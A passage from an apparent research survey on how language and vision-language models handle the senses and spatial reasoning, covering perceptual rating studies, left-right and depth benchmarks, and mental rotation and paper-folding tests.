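| Touch | 1.25 | −0.43 | 3.98 | 3.84 |
| Taste | 2.79 | 0.05 | 5.46 | 5.03 |
| Smell | 2.26 | 0.30 | 4.85 | 4.22 |
| Inside the body | 1.84 | 0.11 | 3.46 | 4.06 |

Sight had the smallest gap in GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini, and the second smallest in GPT-3.5. Taste had the largest gap in every model except GPT-4. This is almost the reverse of the results in PerceptualQA, where models did well on taste and badly on sight.

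*Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports a more mixed result from four OpenAI models and 3,611 words. Each model rated every word ten times, and the researchers correlated its average ratings with the human averages. For comparison, they repeatedly split the human raters into two groups of ten and correlated the two groups' ratings.

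| Sense | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | 0.360 | 0.332 | 0.690 | 0.439 | 0.696 |
| Hearing | 0.535 | 0.627 | 0.713 | 0.694 | 0.781 |
| Touch | −0.098 | 0.376 | 0.697 | 0.604 | 0.757 |
| Taste | 0.387 | 0.401 | 0.474 | 0.479 | 0.474 |
| Smell | 0.257 | 0.454 | 0.574 | 0.575 | 0.562 |
| Inside the body | 0.549 | 0.549 | 0.660 | 0.725 | 0.707 |

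On sight, GPT-4 agreed with people's ratings as closely as people agreed with each other. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the correlation with people's ratings was lowest for sight, although both models accept pictures. The GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini results are the best support in the rating studies for a weakness in sight, but they may not be stable. *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) used a different set of words and reports a correlation of −0.08 on sight for GPT-4o mini, where Lee and colleagues had found 0.332. Sight was again the model's lowest dimension.

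Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on human ratings of English words and tested it on an evaluation set of 1,572 words. The correlation rose above 0.8 on seven of the eleven dimensions. The lowest was 0.56, for taste, so the correlation for sight must have risen from −0.08 to at least 0.56. Ratings of one set of words can't teach a model how the things named by other words look. The model probably had most of the relevant knowledge already and learned from the fine-tuning how people use the scale. A version fine-tuned on question-and-answer data about the senses improved much less on the ratings, so the benefit depended heavily on the format of the training data.

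Trott and Bergen (2026), in *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, point out that "table" could mean a piece of furniture or a grid of data, and that a rating of the word without context tends to reflect the more common and more concrete meaning. They collected human ratings for 112 ambiguous words, each in four sentences. The correlation between GPT-4's ratings of the same sentences and people's ranged from 0.45 to 0.75, depending on the dimension, and was higher for the senses than for movement. People also agreed with each other more about the senses, which may explain part of that difference.

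A more basic limit is that the ratings measure how strongly people connect a concept with a sense, not what the concept looks or feels like. A model could correctly rate "triangle" as highly visual without knowing what shape a triangle becomes when folded. The rating studies therefore do not test spatial knowledge. They can test the claim that models are worse at sight in general, but they give it little consistent support.

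In *Words that make SENSE*, Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026) show how much the choice of measure matters. Using 34,110 words and phrases, they trained a small network to predict the Lancaster ratings from the vectors of three older text-only models. The prediction error was lowest for taste and smell and highest for sight and hearing. However, most words have taste and smell ratings close to zero, so even always predicting the average would give small errors there.

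In a second experiment, 281 students saw sets of seven made-up words, such as "rehotes", and chose the three that best fitted a given sense. Only the form of the words could guide their choices. The network's predictions correlated significantly with the students' choices for sight (0.56), hearing (0.69) and taste (0.54), but not for smell or touch. These results concern associations between spelling and the senses, so we can infer little from them about what a multimodal model learns from pictures.

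### Whether pictures improve the ratings

Xu and colleagues also tested whether training on pictures brings a model's ratings closer to people's. They treated GPT-3.5 and PaLM as text-only and GPT-4 and Gemini as visually trained. For each of 18 dimensions, including non-sensory ones such as emotional arousal, they measured how strongly the human ratings correlated with those for sight. The correlation was 0.69 for imageability (how easy something is to imagine) and 0.01 for taste. They then examined whether the newer model had improved most on the dimensions closest to sight.

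The link with sight explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not isolate the effect of pictures, because the companies disclose little about training. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also differ in many other ways, including size. The individual-level gaps complicate the result too, because from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 the gap shrank by 1.91 on sight but by 2.74 on taste, which pictures hardly cover.

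Lee and colleagues chose GPT-4 and GPT-4o as a fairer pair, assuming that the two are similar in size and that GPT-4o has stronger multimodal abilities. GPT-4o's ratings were further from people's. By their measure, 74% of its word profiles fell within the normal variation between groups of people, compared with 83% of GPT-4's. Their assumption about size may be wrong, since they based it partly on prices and GPT-4 cost twelve times as much per input token.

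Researchers even disagree about whether the GPT-4 release in this comparison is a visual model. Lee and colleagues list it as accepting text and pictures, but *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, by Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, used the same release in 2025 and described it as text-only. If the text-only description is right, the best match to human ratings of sight came from a model that had never been given a picture.

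An earlier paper, *Can Language Models Understand Physical Concepts?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023), found a clearer benefit from pictures. It tested models on visual concepts such as shape and material, and on "embodied" concepts that people learn by interacting with things, such as temperature. OPT, a text-only model with 175 billion parameters, was 85% accurate on material, close to human accuracy, but no better than guessing on mass. CLIP and BLIP, both trained on pictures with text, reached human level on the embodied concepts. Transferring this knowledge into a text-only model improved it as much as making it 134 times larger.

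The benefit appeared largely in properties that people learn by handling things, so it is hard to interpret as visual knowledge. Later text-only models have also improved a great deal on such properties. Qwen2-72B scored 84% on PerceptualQA's touch questions, which cover properties such as weight and temperature, and its vision-language counterpart scored 86.5%.

### What blind adults know about appearance

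People blind from birth offer another way to separate sight from space, because they learn about shape and position without seeing. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) gave 20 such people and two groups of sighted adults cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or in print, and asked them to sort the cards into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers calculated how often members of a group put both in the same pile, then correlated the results of the blind and sighted groups.

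The correlation was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and 0.35 for colour. Sighted participants sorted animals consistently by colour, for example into pink and white piles, but blind participants did not. The models in PerceptualQA showed the opposite pattern, scoring near the students on colour and very low on shape and position. This suggests that a lack of sight alone does not produce the models' pattern of errors.

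The comparison is loose, though, because sorting animals by shape involves no rotation or folding, and a person can do much of it by knowing what kind of animal each one is. Blind participants' shape piles followed evolutionary relationships about as closely as sighted participants' did. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people infer appearance from kind, for example by reasoning that a robin has feathers because it is a bird. That method fails for colour, which varies widely among related animals.

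Inferring an object's properties from its kind also leaves gaps in detail. The summary of *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that, in the same experiments, blind and sighted participants both ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows in size, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. Animals may be an unusually hard case, since people seldom touch wild ones. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind and sighted people differed most on animals, while blind people gestured as often as sighted people for objects they could hold and use.

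Researchers disagree about why colour was so difficult. Kim and colleagues found that sighted people could put colour into words more easily than shape or texture, and argued that blind people should therefore have known colours best if they learned appearance from descriptions. Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people’s language is not helpful for blind individuals’ acquisition*, replied that people seldom mention typical colours because everyone already knows them. In 750 million words of film and television subtitles, only 25% of the colours mentioned with these animals were the typical ones. People spoke of white elephants more often than grey ones. Ostarek and colleagues add that blind people must also learn which kind an animal belongs to largely through language.

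Their point helps to explain why language models do better on colour. A model is trained on far more language than any person hears. Xu and colleagues estimate that GPT-3's training text would take a person 20,000 years to read. Even rare statements about colour would occur many times in so much text, which also includes reference works that state facts people leave out of conversation.

Blind people and models also seem to use language differently. Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 blind adults, 59 sighted adults and GPT-4 how many colours 60 man-made objects were likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual. Blind individuals' answers correlated at 0.59 on average with those of a sighted reference group, while GPT-4's answers correlated at 0.50 with those of both blind and sighted people.

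For the differences within pairs, GPT-4's answers agreed with those of the blind group (0.60) but not significantly with those of the sighted group (0.23). Blind participants tended to explain their answers by purpose, for example that colours in a children's book hold a child's attention. The test covered only the number of colours, so it shows that text carries some information about appearance, but not how much it carries about shape.

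### One question through several senses

The most direct test would ask a model the same question in several forms, such as a picture, a recording and a written description. None of the studies above does this, although some ask the same question about different senses in words. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* compared GPT models' judgments of how similar pairs of sensations were with six existing sets of human judgments, and found significant correlations in all six.

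Researchers working with Bedny used the same kind of written scenario to ask GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and blind and sighted adults whether someone could see or hear a thing, given how far away it was and how long the person looked or listened. Blind and sighted people gave highly consistent answers. Unlike PerceptualQA, these questions test one spatial factor, distance, in both sight and hearing.

Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, suggest extending the approach of Xu and colleagues to models trained on sound or smell. Researchers could then measure how much each sense adds to what a model learns from language and pictures. Open models that accept both pictures and audio already allow a direct comparison between sight and hearing. A researcher could show a model a car moving from left to right, play it a stereo recording of the same car, and describe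 the scene in words. This would require the model's audio input to preserve the difference between the two channels.

Experiments already test people's spatial skill by touch, but a model would need the touch described in words. *Adults’ spatial scaling of tactile maps* compared 29 adults who had lost their sight between the ages of 3 and 39 with 29 blindfolded sighted adults on maps they explored by touch. A written version of such a task, describing what a finger feels as it moves across a raised map, would test a model's grasp of position without asking what anything looks like.

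## Spatial relations: left and right, above and below, near and far

PerceptualQA tested spatial knowledge without pictures. When a VLM has a picture, the simplest spatial questions are about relations between two visible things, such as which is on the left or which is nearer. The correct answer depends on the reference frame, meaning the position and directions from which we judge the relation.

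Suppose a photograph shows a parked car from the side, with its bonnet pointing left. A ball lies on the ground just beyond the bonnet, and a man stands on the far side of the car, facing the camera. In the viewer's frame of reference, the ball is to the left of the car. In the car's own frame, it is in front of the car, because a car has a front wherever we stand. For the man, who faces the camera, it is to the right of the car. All three answers are correct, so the question "left or right?" is ambiguous unless it specifies a frame. Above and below cause less trouble because gravity sets the same vertical for the viewer, the car and the man. Near and far depend on whose position we measure from.

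Captions on the internet mix frames of reference. *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023) points out that "left" in a caption may be the photographer's left or the subject's, and that "in front of" may mean closer to the camera or in the direction someone is facing. Most benchmarks use the viewer's frame. Vision-language models also tend to default to the camera's viewpoint when a question is ambiguous, according to research that Cui and colleagues review.

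### From What'sUp to the benchmarks of 2026

Ordinary photographs make it hard to test spatial relations, because a model can guess that a mug is on a table and not under it. To prevent this, Kamath and colleagues built the What'sUp benchmark from 820 photographs they took themselves, in 205 sets of four. Each set shows the same two objects in four arrangements. In about half of the sets, an object is on, under, left of or right of a table or chair. In the rest, a small object is in front of, behind, left of or right of another on a black tabletop. The model receives one photograph with four captions that differ only in the preposition and has to pick the right one, so random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

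The best of the 18 models tested scored 47.8%. CLIP scored 31.0% in its smaller version and 26.1% in its larger one. People with graduate training in language processing checked a sample of 100 items and found the right caption obvious in every case. The models also did poorly on two sets of ordinary photographs, where they chose between two captions for each photograph and the best scores were 71.0% and 68.1%.

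A control with colours suggests that the problem was specific to space. Kamath and colleagues edited some of the photographs to make the object red, yellow, green or blue, and asked four CLIP-style models to choose among captions with different colours. The models were right every time, but averaged 31% on the prepositions. PerceptualQA showed the same division between colour and space, although here the models had the pictures.

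What'sUp no longer separates good models from poor ones. *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, published in June 2026, describes it and similar early two-object tests as largely saturated. Newer benchmarks use cluttered scenes and multi-step questions.

*SpatiaLab* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) has 1,400 questions about real photographs. The photographs contain 21 objects on average, about half of them partly hidden. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the four-option version. The "best model" column takes the highest score in each category, so it overstates the performance of any single model.

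| Category | Best model | Humans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative positioning | 66.04 | 91.51 | 25.47 |
| Depth and occlusion | 58.30 | 74.13 | 15.83 |
| Orientation | 60.40 | 91.58 | 31.18 |
| Size and scale | 55.16 | 88.89 | 33.73 |
| Navigation | 56.54 | 87.76 | 31.22 |
| 3D geometry | 51.26 | 93.70 | 42.44 |

Relative positioning, the category closest to What'sUp, had the highest model score. Over all questions in multiple-choice form, the open model InternVL3.5-72B did best, with 54.93% against 87.57% for people. On the open-ended version, the best model score fell to 40.93% (GPT-5-mini) and the human score to 64.93%. Wasi and colleagues also fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 40% of the questions. On the remaining questions, it gained 11 points in the multiple-choice version but only 1 point in the open-ended version, so it probably learned mostly how to choose among the options.

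The models in SpatiaLab date from 2024 and 2025, and the proprietary ones include several small versions. The leading models of late 2026 do much better on some comparable questions. *FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives models a picture and a description of a movement, such as shifting an object some centimetres to one side, and asks about the resulting scene. The table shows accuracy in per cent on photographs of tabletops from robot experiments, with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 at their highest reasoning settings.

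| Question | Chance | Humans | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 50.0 | 86.7 | 95.0 | 91.1 | 52.2 |
| Nearer the camera or farther | 50.0 | 70.4 | 83.3 | 79.3 | 62.1 |
| Hidden or visible | 50.0 | 73.6 | 86.7 | 100.0 | 37.2 |
| Number of objects nearby | 25.1 | 63.5 | 82.3 | 82.1 | 38.2 |
| All questions | 37.6 | 77.2 | 89.9 | 88.9 | 42.7 |

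Both leading models beat the human baseline overall and in each of these categories. The baseline is rough because it comes from 403 answers across seven categories. Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra on half of the questions and Claude Fable 5.1 on a fifth. Even so, the difference between these models and the small open one is very large.

In simulated rooms, the leading models scored slightly below people. GPT-6 Astra scored 60.2% and the human participants 64.2%, although the model answered 98% of the left-or-right questions there correctly. When Liu and colleagues showed the models the scene after the movement instead of describing the movement, accuracy on the photographs rose by 3.1 points for GPT-6 Astra, 5.0 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 13.0 for Qwen3-VL-8B, but most of Qwen3-VL-8B's errors remained.

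### Left and right

The results on left and right are the most consistent. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* used 1,047 questions about where one thing lies relative to another from the camera's viewpoint, and scored the left–right, above–below and front–back questions separately. It then ran the blank-image control with a grey rectangle. Each question had two options, and the table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B in per cent.

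| Axis | With the picture | With a grey image |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right | 82.4 | 49.4 |
| Above and below | 58.5 | 59.6 |
| Front and back | 31.4 | 45.1 |

Without the picture, accuracy on left and right fell to chance in every capable model among the 14 open VLMs in the study, which range from 2 to 27 billion parameters. Some small models could not do the task even with the picture. SmolVLM, with 2.2 billion parameters, was near chance on left and right, and in the Gemma 3 family accuracy with the picture rose from 50% to 67% as the models grew.

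Leading models now make few errors of this kind. Besides their scores in FlowBench, OpenAI's Astra and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash have averages of 95% and 96.7% over five runs on a set of left-or-right questions, according to *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026). The set has only 12 questions, so it can't show which model is better.

Many of the remaining errors in smaller models have little to do with confusing the two sides. Cui and colleagues swapped the objects in each question, for example from "Is the cup left or right of the plate?" to "Is the plate left or right of the cup?" The answer should change, but in 64–93% of the errors on left–right and up–down questions, the model gave the same answer both times. It may have failed to connect the relation with the right object, or it may have ignored the second object and reported which half of the picture the first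 was in. The swap alone doesn't distinguish these explanations. The smallest Qwen2.5-VL model also tended to answer "left". In 93% of its errors on left–right questions, it gave the same answer as it did for a blank image.

### Above and below

The grey image made no difference to Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on above and below. The model mostly answered "above". It was right in about 99% of cases where the answer was "above" and about 40% where it was "below". The researchers also tried a photograph from a different question, to check that the grey rectangle had not confused the model. Accuracy on left and right again dropped to chance, and accuracy on above and below hardly changed.

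This habit can mislead researchers who look for hidden knowledge inside a model. The team found a direction in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's internal numbers that distinguished above from below, and strengthened it. Accuracy rose from 59% to 79%, but the gain was almost as large with the grey image (19 points against 21), so the change had reinforced the model's usual guess rather than recovered knowledge it was not using.

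The other capable models in the study also relied mainly on such defaults for above and below. But VLMs don't always ignore the picture for this axis. In What'sUp, the answers "on" and "under" did depend on the picture in the models that the researchers checked. Cui and colleagues found the same for up and down by altering the encoder's position code. Mirroring only the vertical part of the code, with the pixels unchanged, changed many more up–down answers on What'sUp than shuffling the rows in other ways did. Contact between two things on a table may be easier to read from a picture than the relative height of two objects some distance apart.

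FlowBench has no questions about above and below, so there is less evidence on this relation for the leading models of 2026 than for the open models.

### Near and far

A photograph doesn't record distance, so a model has to infer it from clues. One useful clue is height in the picture. For a level camera at height h above a flat floor, a point on the floor at distance d appears

y = f × h / d

pixels below the horizon, where f is the focal length of the lens measured in pixels. With a camera 1.5 metres above the floor and f = 1,000, the foot of a chair 3 metres away lies 500 pixels below the horizon and the foot of a chair 6 metres away only 250 pixels below it. The farther chair is higher in the picture. The rule fails when the two things do not stand on the same surface, and it reverses above the horizon. Of two lamps on a ceiling, the nearer one is higher in the picture.

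Models often treat the higher object in a picture as the farther one even when it is nearer. *Why Far Looks Up* (Min, Jung and colleagues, 2026) divides the distance questions in two existing benchmarks into consistent ones, in which the farther object is higher in the picture, and counter ones, in which it is lower. Only about 11% of the questions in each benchmark were counter questions, so a model that always chose the higher object as the farther one would score well without judging distance.

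Because photographs contain other clues, Min and colleagues also rendered a tunnel and placed two objects at fixed distances on its walls, floor or ceiling. Moving an object around the tunnel at the same distance changes its height in the picture but not the correct answer. Their test, SpatialTunnel, uses 16 positions for each object, or 256 combinations. The table shows accuracy on the two benchmarks and, for the tunnel, the average probability the model gave to the right answer, all in per cent. Each cell lists the result for consistent questions first and counter questions second.

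| Model | EmbSpatial-Bench | CV-Bench, 3D part | SpatialTunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.7 / 32.6 | 75.5 / 55.4 | 77.6 / 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, fine-tuned on 2 million spatial examples | 60.9 / 24.0 | 62.0 / 53.8 | 64.8 / 35.3 |
| RoboRefer-2B, trained on more than 20 million spatial examples | 87.0 / 59.7 | 98.9 / 95.4 | 81.6 / 77.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 73.3 / 41.7 | 98.1 / 90.8 | 94.8 / 88.0 |

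All the models did better on the consistent questions than on the counter questions. Fine-tuning widened the gap for the small Qwen model on EmbSpatial-Bench, but the same training nearly eliminated the gap on CV-Bench for NVILA-Lite-2B, a model of similar size. The two strongest models had small gaps on CV-Bench and in the tunnel but still scored around 30 points lower on the counter questions of EmbSpatial-Bench.

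To see whether the models represent height and distance separately, Min and colleagues compared the internal numbers for two versions of a question with the objects in opposite order. Subtracting one list from the other gives a vector for the relation. They averaged these vectors for each of the four relations *above*, *below*, *far* and *close*, and calculated

E = ¼ [cos(above, far) + cos(below, close) − cos(above, close) − cos(below, far)].

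E is zero if height and distance are independent and positive if *above* points in the same direction as *far*. It ranged from 0.28 to 0.61 in the models for which it was reported. It was 0.36 in RoboRefer and 0.54 in the model RoboRefer was developed from.

Apparent size can mislead models about distance, as height can. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models on rendered scenes in which neither clue was related to distance, and on photographs in which both pointed to the wrong answer. The models' answers followed the clues. For example, in a picture of a mug on a nearby table and a sofa across the room, the sofa is larger, so a model may judge it to be nearer.

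In ordinary photographs, the leading models of 2026 have mostly outgrown the shortcut of taking the lower object in a picture to be the nearer one. *CueClash* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 correctly answered 98.2% of the 600 CV-Bench questions on distance from the camera, Gemini 3.6 Flash 95.7% and GPT-5.5 95.0%. Their errors were concentrated in the 88 photographs where the lower object was farther away. The published gaps imply accuracy of about 90%, 77% and 80% on these photographs. But in rendered scenes where pedestals made height misleading, the three models together got 47 of 48 answers right. In photographs, they may go wrong mainly where it is hard to see what the objects are standing on.

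The front–back results in the grey-image study look much worse, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B scoring 31.4%. A model that ignored the picture would score around 50%, so this one must have been using the picture but reversing front and back. Most of the larger open models in the study did the same, and in two model families the larger models made the error more often. InternVL3's accuracy fell from 38% to 31% to 28% as model size increased.

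These results may reflect a difference in reference frames more than an inability to judge distance. The same Qwen model correctly answered which of two things was closer to the camera in another benchmark, 3DSRBench, and which was in front on the tabletops of What'sUp. The researchers suspect that the model learned a different convention for "front" from the one the benchmark uses for the camera's viewpoint. Wording alone does not explain the results, because replacing "front" and "back" with "closer" and "farther" left the score at 32.7%. The test also had only 153 front–back questions.

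### Comparing sizes and changing the viewpoint

Harder spatial relations combine near and far with another property, such as size. In one of CueClash's rendered scenes, a pink cube, a purple cylinder and an orange sphere stand on the ground, and the question is whether the cube would fit between the other two. It would, because the gap is 1.85 units wide on the ground and the cube is 1.12. In the picture, however, the cube is 132 pixels wide and the gap only 60, because the cube is much closer to the camera. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that the cube would not fit. After the researchers added a map of the scene from above, all three answered correctly.

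CueClash is split evenly between questions where a simple reading of the picture gives the right answer and questions where it gives the wrong one. On the misleading questions about whether something fits, GPT-5.5 was right 33% of the time, which is worse than chance. More reasoning raised this to 57%. When the prompt gave the objects' positions on the ground and an exact definition of each relation, all three models answered 99–100% of the questions correctly. They can therefore work out from the layout whether something fits, but they can't reliably recover the layout from the picture.

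The researchers also had each model draw the scene from above. The maps mostly put the objects in the right order of distance but compressed the distances. Claude Opus 5.5's maps kept 83% of the true ratio of depth to width. GPT-5.5's kept 61%, no better than copying positions straight from the picture. People make a similar error when they judge shapes on the ground, so human vision doesn't meet the standard of a perfect map either, though CueClash has no human scores.

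Models have similar trouble judging which of two objects in a photograph is closer to a third. GPT-5.5 scored 90.3% on CV-Bench's questions of this kind. Nearly all its errors came from the 119 photographs in which the closer object looked farther from the third in the picture, where it was right only about half the time.

Changes of viewpoint remain hard even for newer models. *Same Space or Not* (2026) tests whether models can find contradictions between views of a scene and credits them for selecting the right view. People scored 83.3% and GPT-6 Astra Pro 39.7%. The difference was largest for rotations, where people scored 76.01% and no VLM scored above 9.54%. About 30% of the correct selections by six models came with explanations that did not properly support them, so these low scores probably still overstate how often the models understood the scene.

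The gap between models and people is smaller on interactive puzzles, but still clear. In *TuringSpace* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved all three versions of a task 58.4% of the time, compared with 84.8% for people. Many models solved one version and failed another, so a single success is weak evidence that a model has mastered the task.

*S-Mind* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined what goes wrong inside small models when a question requires another person's viewpoint. The researchers trained a probe on models based on Qwen3.5-4B to read the relation between two objects. When they took the scene the model had recorded from the camera's position and rotated it themselves, they got the correct relation for 95% of the questions. When they read the relation directly from the viewpoint the question asked for, it was correct in only 33% of cases at the model's first mention of the objects and 47%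 at the last. In terms of the parked car, the model had recorded where the ball was but had not turned the scene to the man's side.

Even after ordinary fine-tuning on spatial questions, models correctly answered only 53–57% of the questions about how the camera had moved between two pictures. Every error put the second camera on the mirrored side.

Fu and colleagues then added special tokens to the model's sequence and trained them to represent the positions of everything in the scene. Whenever the model starts reasoning about a new viewpoint, it produces the tokens again, and training rewards it for representing the same scene as it would appear from there. The model located points relative to a new viewpoint with 82% accuracy, compared with at most 37% for the other models tested. The best version averaged 74.03% over four spatial benchmarks, half a point above GPT-6 Astra. In a separate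 test, the researchers withheld the special tokens when the model answered, and accuracy fell by only 2.4 points.

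## Geometry: rotating, folding and mirroring shapes

To answer a question about a geometric transformation, a model has to identify the starting shape correctly, apply the change, and then find the relevant property of a result that isn't drawn. With a spatial relation, both objects are in the picture, so the model can in principle read off the answer.

### A flipped rectangle and a folded one

One of the PerceptualQA questions that defeated every model on the first run asks where the bottom edge of a rectangle goes when someone flips the rectangle about its left short side. Put the corners at (0, 0), (4, 0), (4, 2) and (0, 2), so that the left side lies on the line x = 0. The flip sends every point to the other side of that line at the same height:

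(x, y) → (−x, y).

The bottom edge ran from (0, 0) to (4, 0) and now runs from (0, 0) to (−4, 0). Every point is at the same height as before, so this is still the bottom edge.

In the rationale that Yang and colleagues published, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a suitable comparison with a door, but then wrote that the bottom edge would "rotate 180 degrees upward" to the top. An edge can only move from bottom to top if the transformation reverses y, as it does in a flip about the bottom edge, (x, y) → (x, −y), or a half-turn in the plane about a corner, (x, y) → (−x, −y). The model named the right axis but gave the result of a different transformation. It had to output its answer letter before the rationale, so the rationale may justify an answer already given rather than record how the model reached it.

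Answering the question about folding a rectangle so that its top and bottom edges meet requires the same kind of operation on half the sheet. The fold runs along y = 1, and each point above it moves from (x, y) to (x, 2 − y), leaving a 4 by 1 rectangle. "Square" was among the options, but the fold produces a square only if the sheet was twice as tall as it was wide.

### Mental rotation and mirror images

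In the classic 1971 experiment on rotation, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of line drawings of three-dimensional objects, each built from ten cubes with right-angled bends. People had to decide whether the two objects were the same. In some pairs, both drawings showed the same object at different angles. In the others, one object was the mirror image of the other, so no rotation would make them match.

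The time they needed rose linearly with the angle between the objects, by about one second for every 60 degrees. Rotation in depth took no longer than rotation in the plane of the page. Someone comparing lists of parts would have little reason to take longer over larger angles, so psychologists took the result as evidence that people rotate an image in their minds. Hayashi and Hirata (2026), in *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, start from this result and ask whether language models can do anything similar.

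Mirror images make the task hard to solve in words. For example, three cubes in an L with a fourth on top of one end can form two different objects. Seen from the corner of the L, one has the raised cube on its left arm and the other has it on its right. The first description fits both, and they have the same number of cubes and touching faces, but no rotation turns one into the other. Every rotation in space has a matrix with determinant +1, and every mirroring has one with determinant −1. Determinants multiply, so a sequence of rotations also has determinant +1 and can't equal a mirroring.

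### SpatialViz-Bench

*SpatialViz-Bench* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 1,180 questions on rotating, folding, slicing and moving shapes. Programs generated the questions for 11 of its 12 tasks, which lowers the risk that a model's training data included them. In the 3D rotation task, the model is shown a stack of cubes and must pick, from several other stacks, the one that can't be made by rotating the first. The program makes that stack by removing a cube or mirroring the view.

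For the human baseline, Wang and colleagues chose eight graduate students in mechanical engineering and computer science for their strong spatial skills, so the students are not typical adults. They had no time limit and no scratch paper. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the tasks closest to PerceptualQA's geometry questions. "Random" is a simulated guesser.

| Task | Humans | Random | o1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Llama 4 Maverick |
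|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D rotation | 90.00 | 23.75 | 62.50 | 52.50 | 32.50 | 20.00 |
| 3D rotation | 79.16 | 27.50 | 28.75 | 32.50 | 36.25 | 40.00 |
| Paper folding | 93.75 | 19.17 | 28.33 | 43.33 | 18.33 | 16.67 |
| Choosing the flat pattern of a cube | 75.00 | 20.00 | 34.17 | 31.67 | 26.67 | 29.17 |
| Choosing the cube from its flat pattern | 72.92 | 25.83 | 26.67 | 30.00 | 29.17 | 29.17 |

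The open model Llama 4 Maverick scored highest on 3D rotation, at 40.00%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest among proprietary models, at 36.25%. Neither result is much evidence of skill, because the text-only model Qwen2.5-72B scored 35.00% without receiving any pictures. With 80 questions, a score of 40% has a standard error of more than 5 points.

The difference between flat and solid shapes is clearest in OpenAI's o1, which got 62.5% of the 2D rotations right but scored near chance on the 3D ones. A quarter-turn of a flat grid moves each coloured square by a simple rule about rows and columns, which a model that reasons in text can apply. To rotate a stack of cubes, the model first has to work out the depth of every cube from a single view.

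Paper folding also follows a simple rule, but models did badly on it. Each fold is a reflection, so undoing it can double the number of holes. Suppose someone takes a sheet with four columns and four rows, folds the right half over the left, folds the bottom half over the top, and punches a hole in the top left corner. Undoing the second fold copies the hole from row 1 to row 4, and undoing the first copies both holes from column 1 to column 4, which puts a hole in each corner. The wrong options have a hole in a mirrored position, a missing hole, an extra one or a displaced one. The students got 93.75% of these questions right, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, got 43.33%.

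Two annotators, assisted by Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorted the errors of four models into six types. Nearly 60% were errors in reading the figure or in transforming it. Another 23% were poor choices of method, and calculation errors were rare. The annotators classified errors from the models' written explanations, which may not match how the models reached their answers.

Step-by-step reasoning helped only some models. Asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reason before answering raised its score on the whole benchmark from 26.86% to 32.54%, while the open model Kimi-VL dropped from 32.37% to 23.90%. The open models' scores fell most on tasks such as 3D rotation, where the relevant information is hard to put into words.

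Later models have improved on 3D rotation, but slowly. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) reran SpatialViz-Bench on models of the GPT-5 generation and again found 3D rotation much harder than 2D rotation. Hayashi and Hirata then tested newer models on 40 of the 3D rotation problems. GPT-5.2 scored 50.0%, Gemini 3.5 Pro 40.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 37.5% and the open Qwen3-VL-30B 20.0%. Each problem had three options, so guessing would give 33.3%, and all the models except GPT-5.2 were close to that.

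### A tool that turns the object

Language models may fail because they have nowhere to store a three-dimensional object while they turn it. Hayashi and Hirata tested this idea by giving GPT-5.2 a program that stores each object in three dimensions and rotates it on request. When the model writes a command such as "left:30", the program turns the object 30 degrees to the left and returns a picture of the new view. The model can then issue another command or give its answer. Hayashi and Hirata required at least five rounds, because otherwise the model tended to answer at once without using the tool.

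| Condition | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Direct answer, no tool | 50.0 |
| Tool, model plans the rotations | 50–62.5 over ten runs |
| Tool, with advice to view the object from all round | 52.5 in one run |
| Tool, with a command that resets objects to a standard view | 85–97.5, depending on the prompt |

The reset command accounts for the highest scores. The researchers had built all the objects in the same coordinate system, so resetting two matching stacks produced identical pictures. The command did the rotation, and the model only had to compare flat pictures. The model got up to 39 of 40 problems right this way, so it could tell which stack was different once the stacks were lined up. When it had to choose the direction and size of each turn itself, it got only five more problems right in its best run than it did without the tool.

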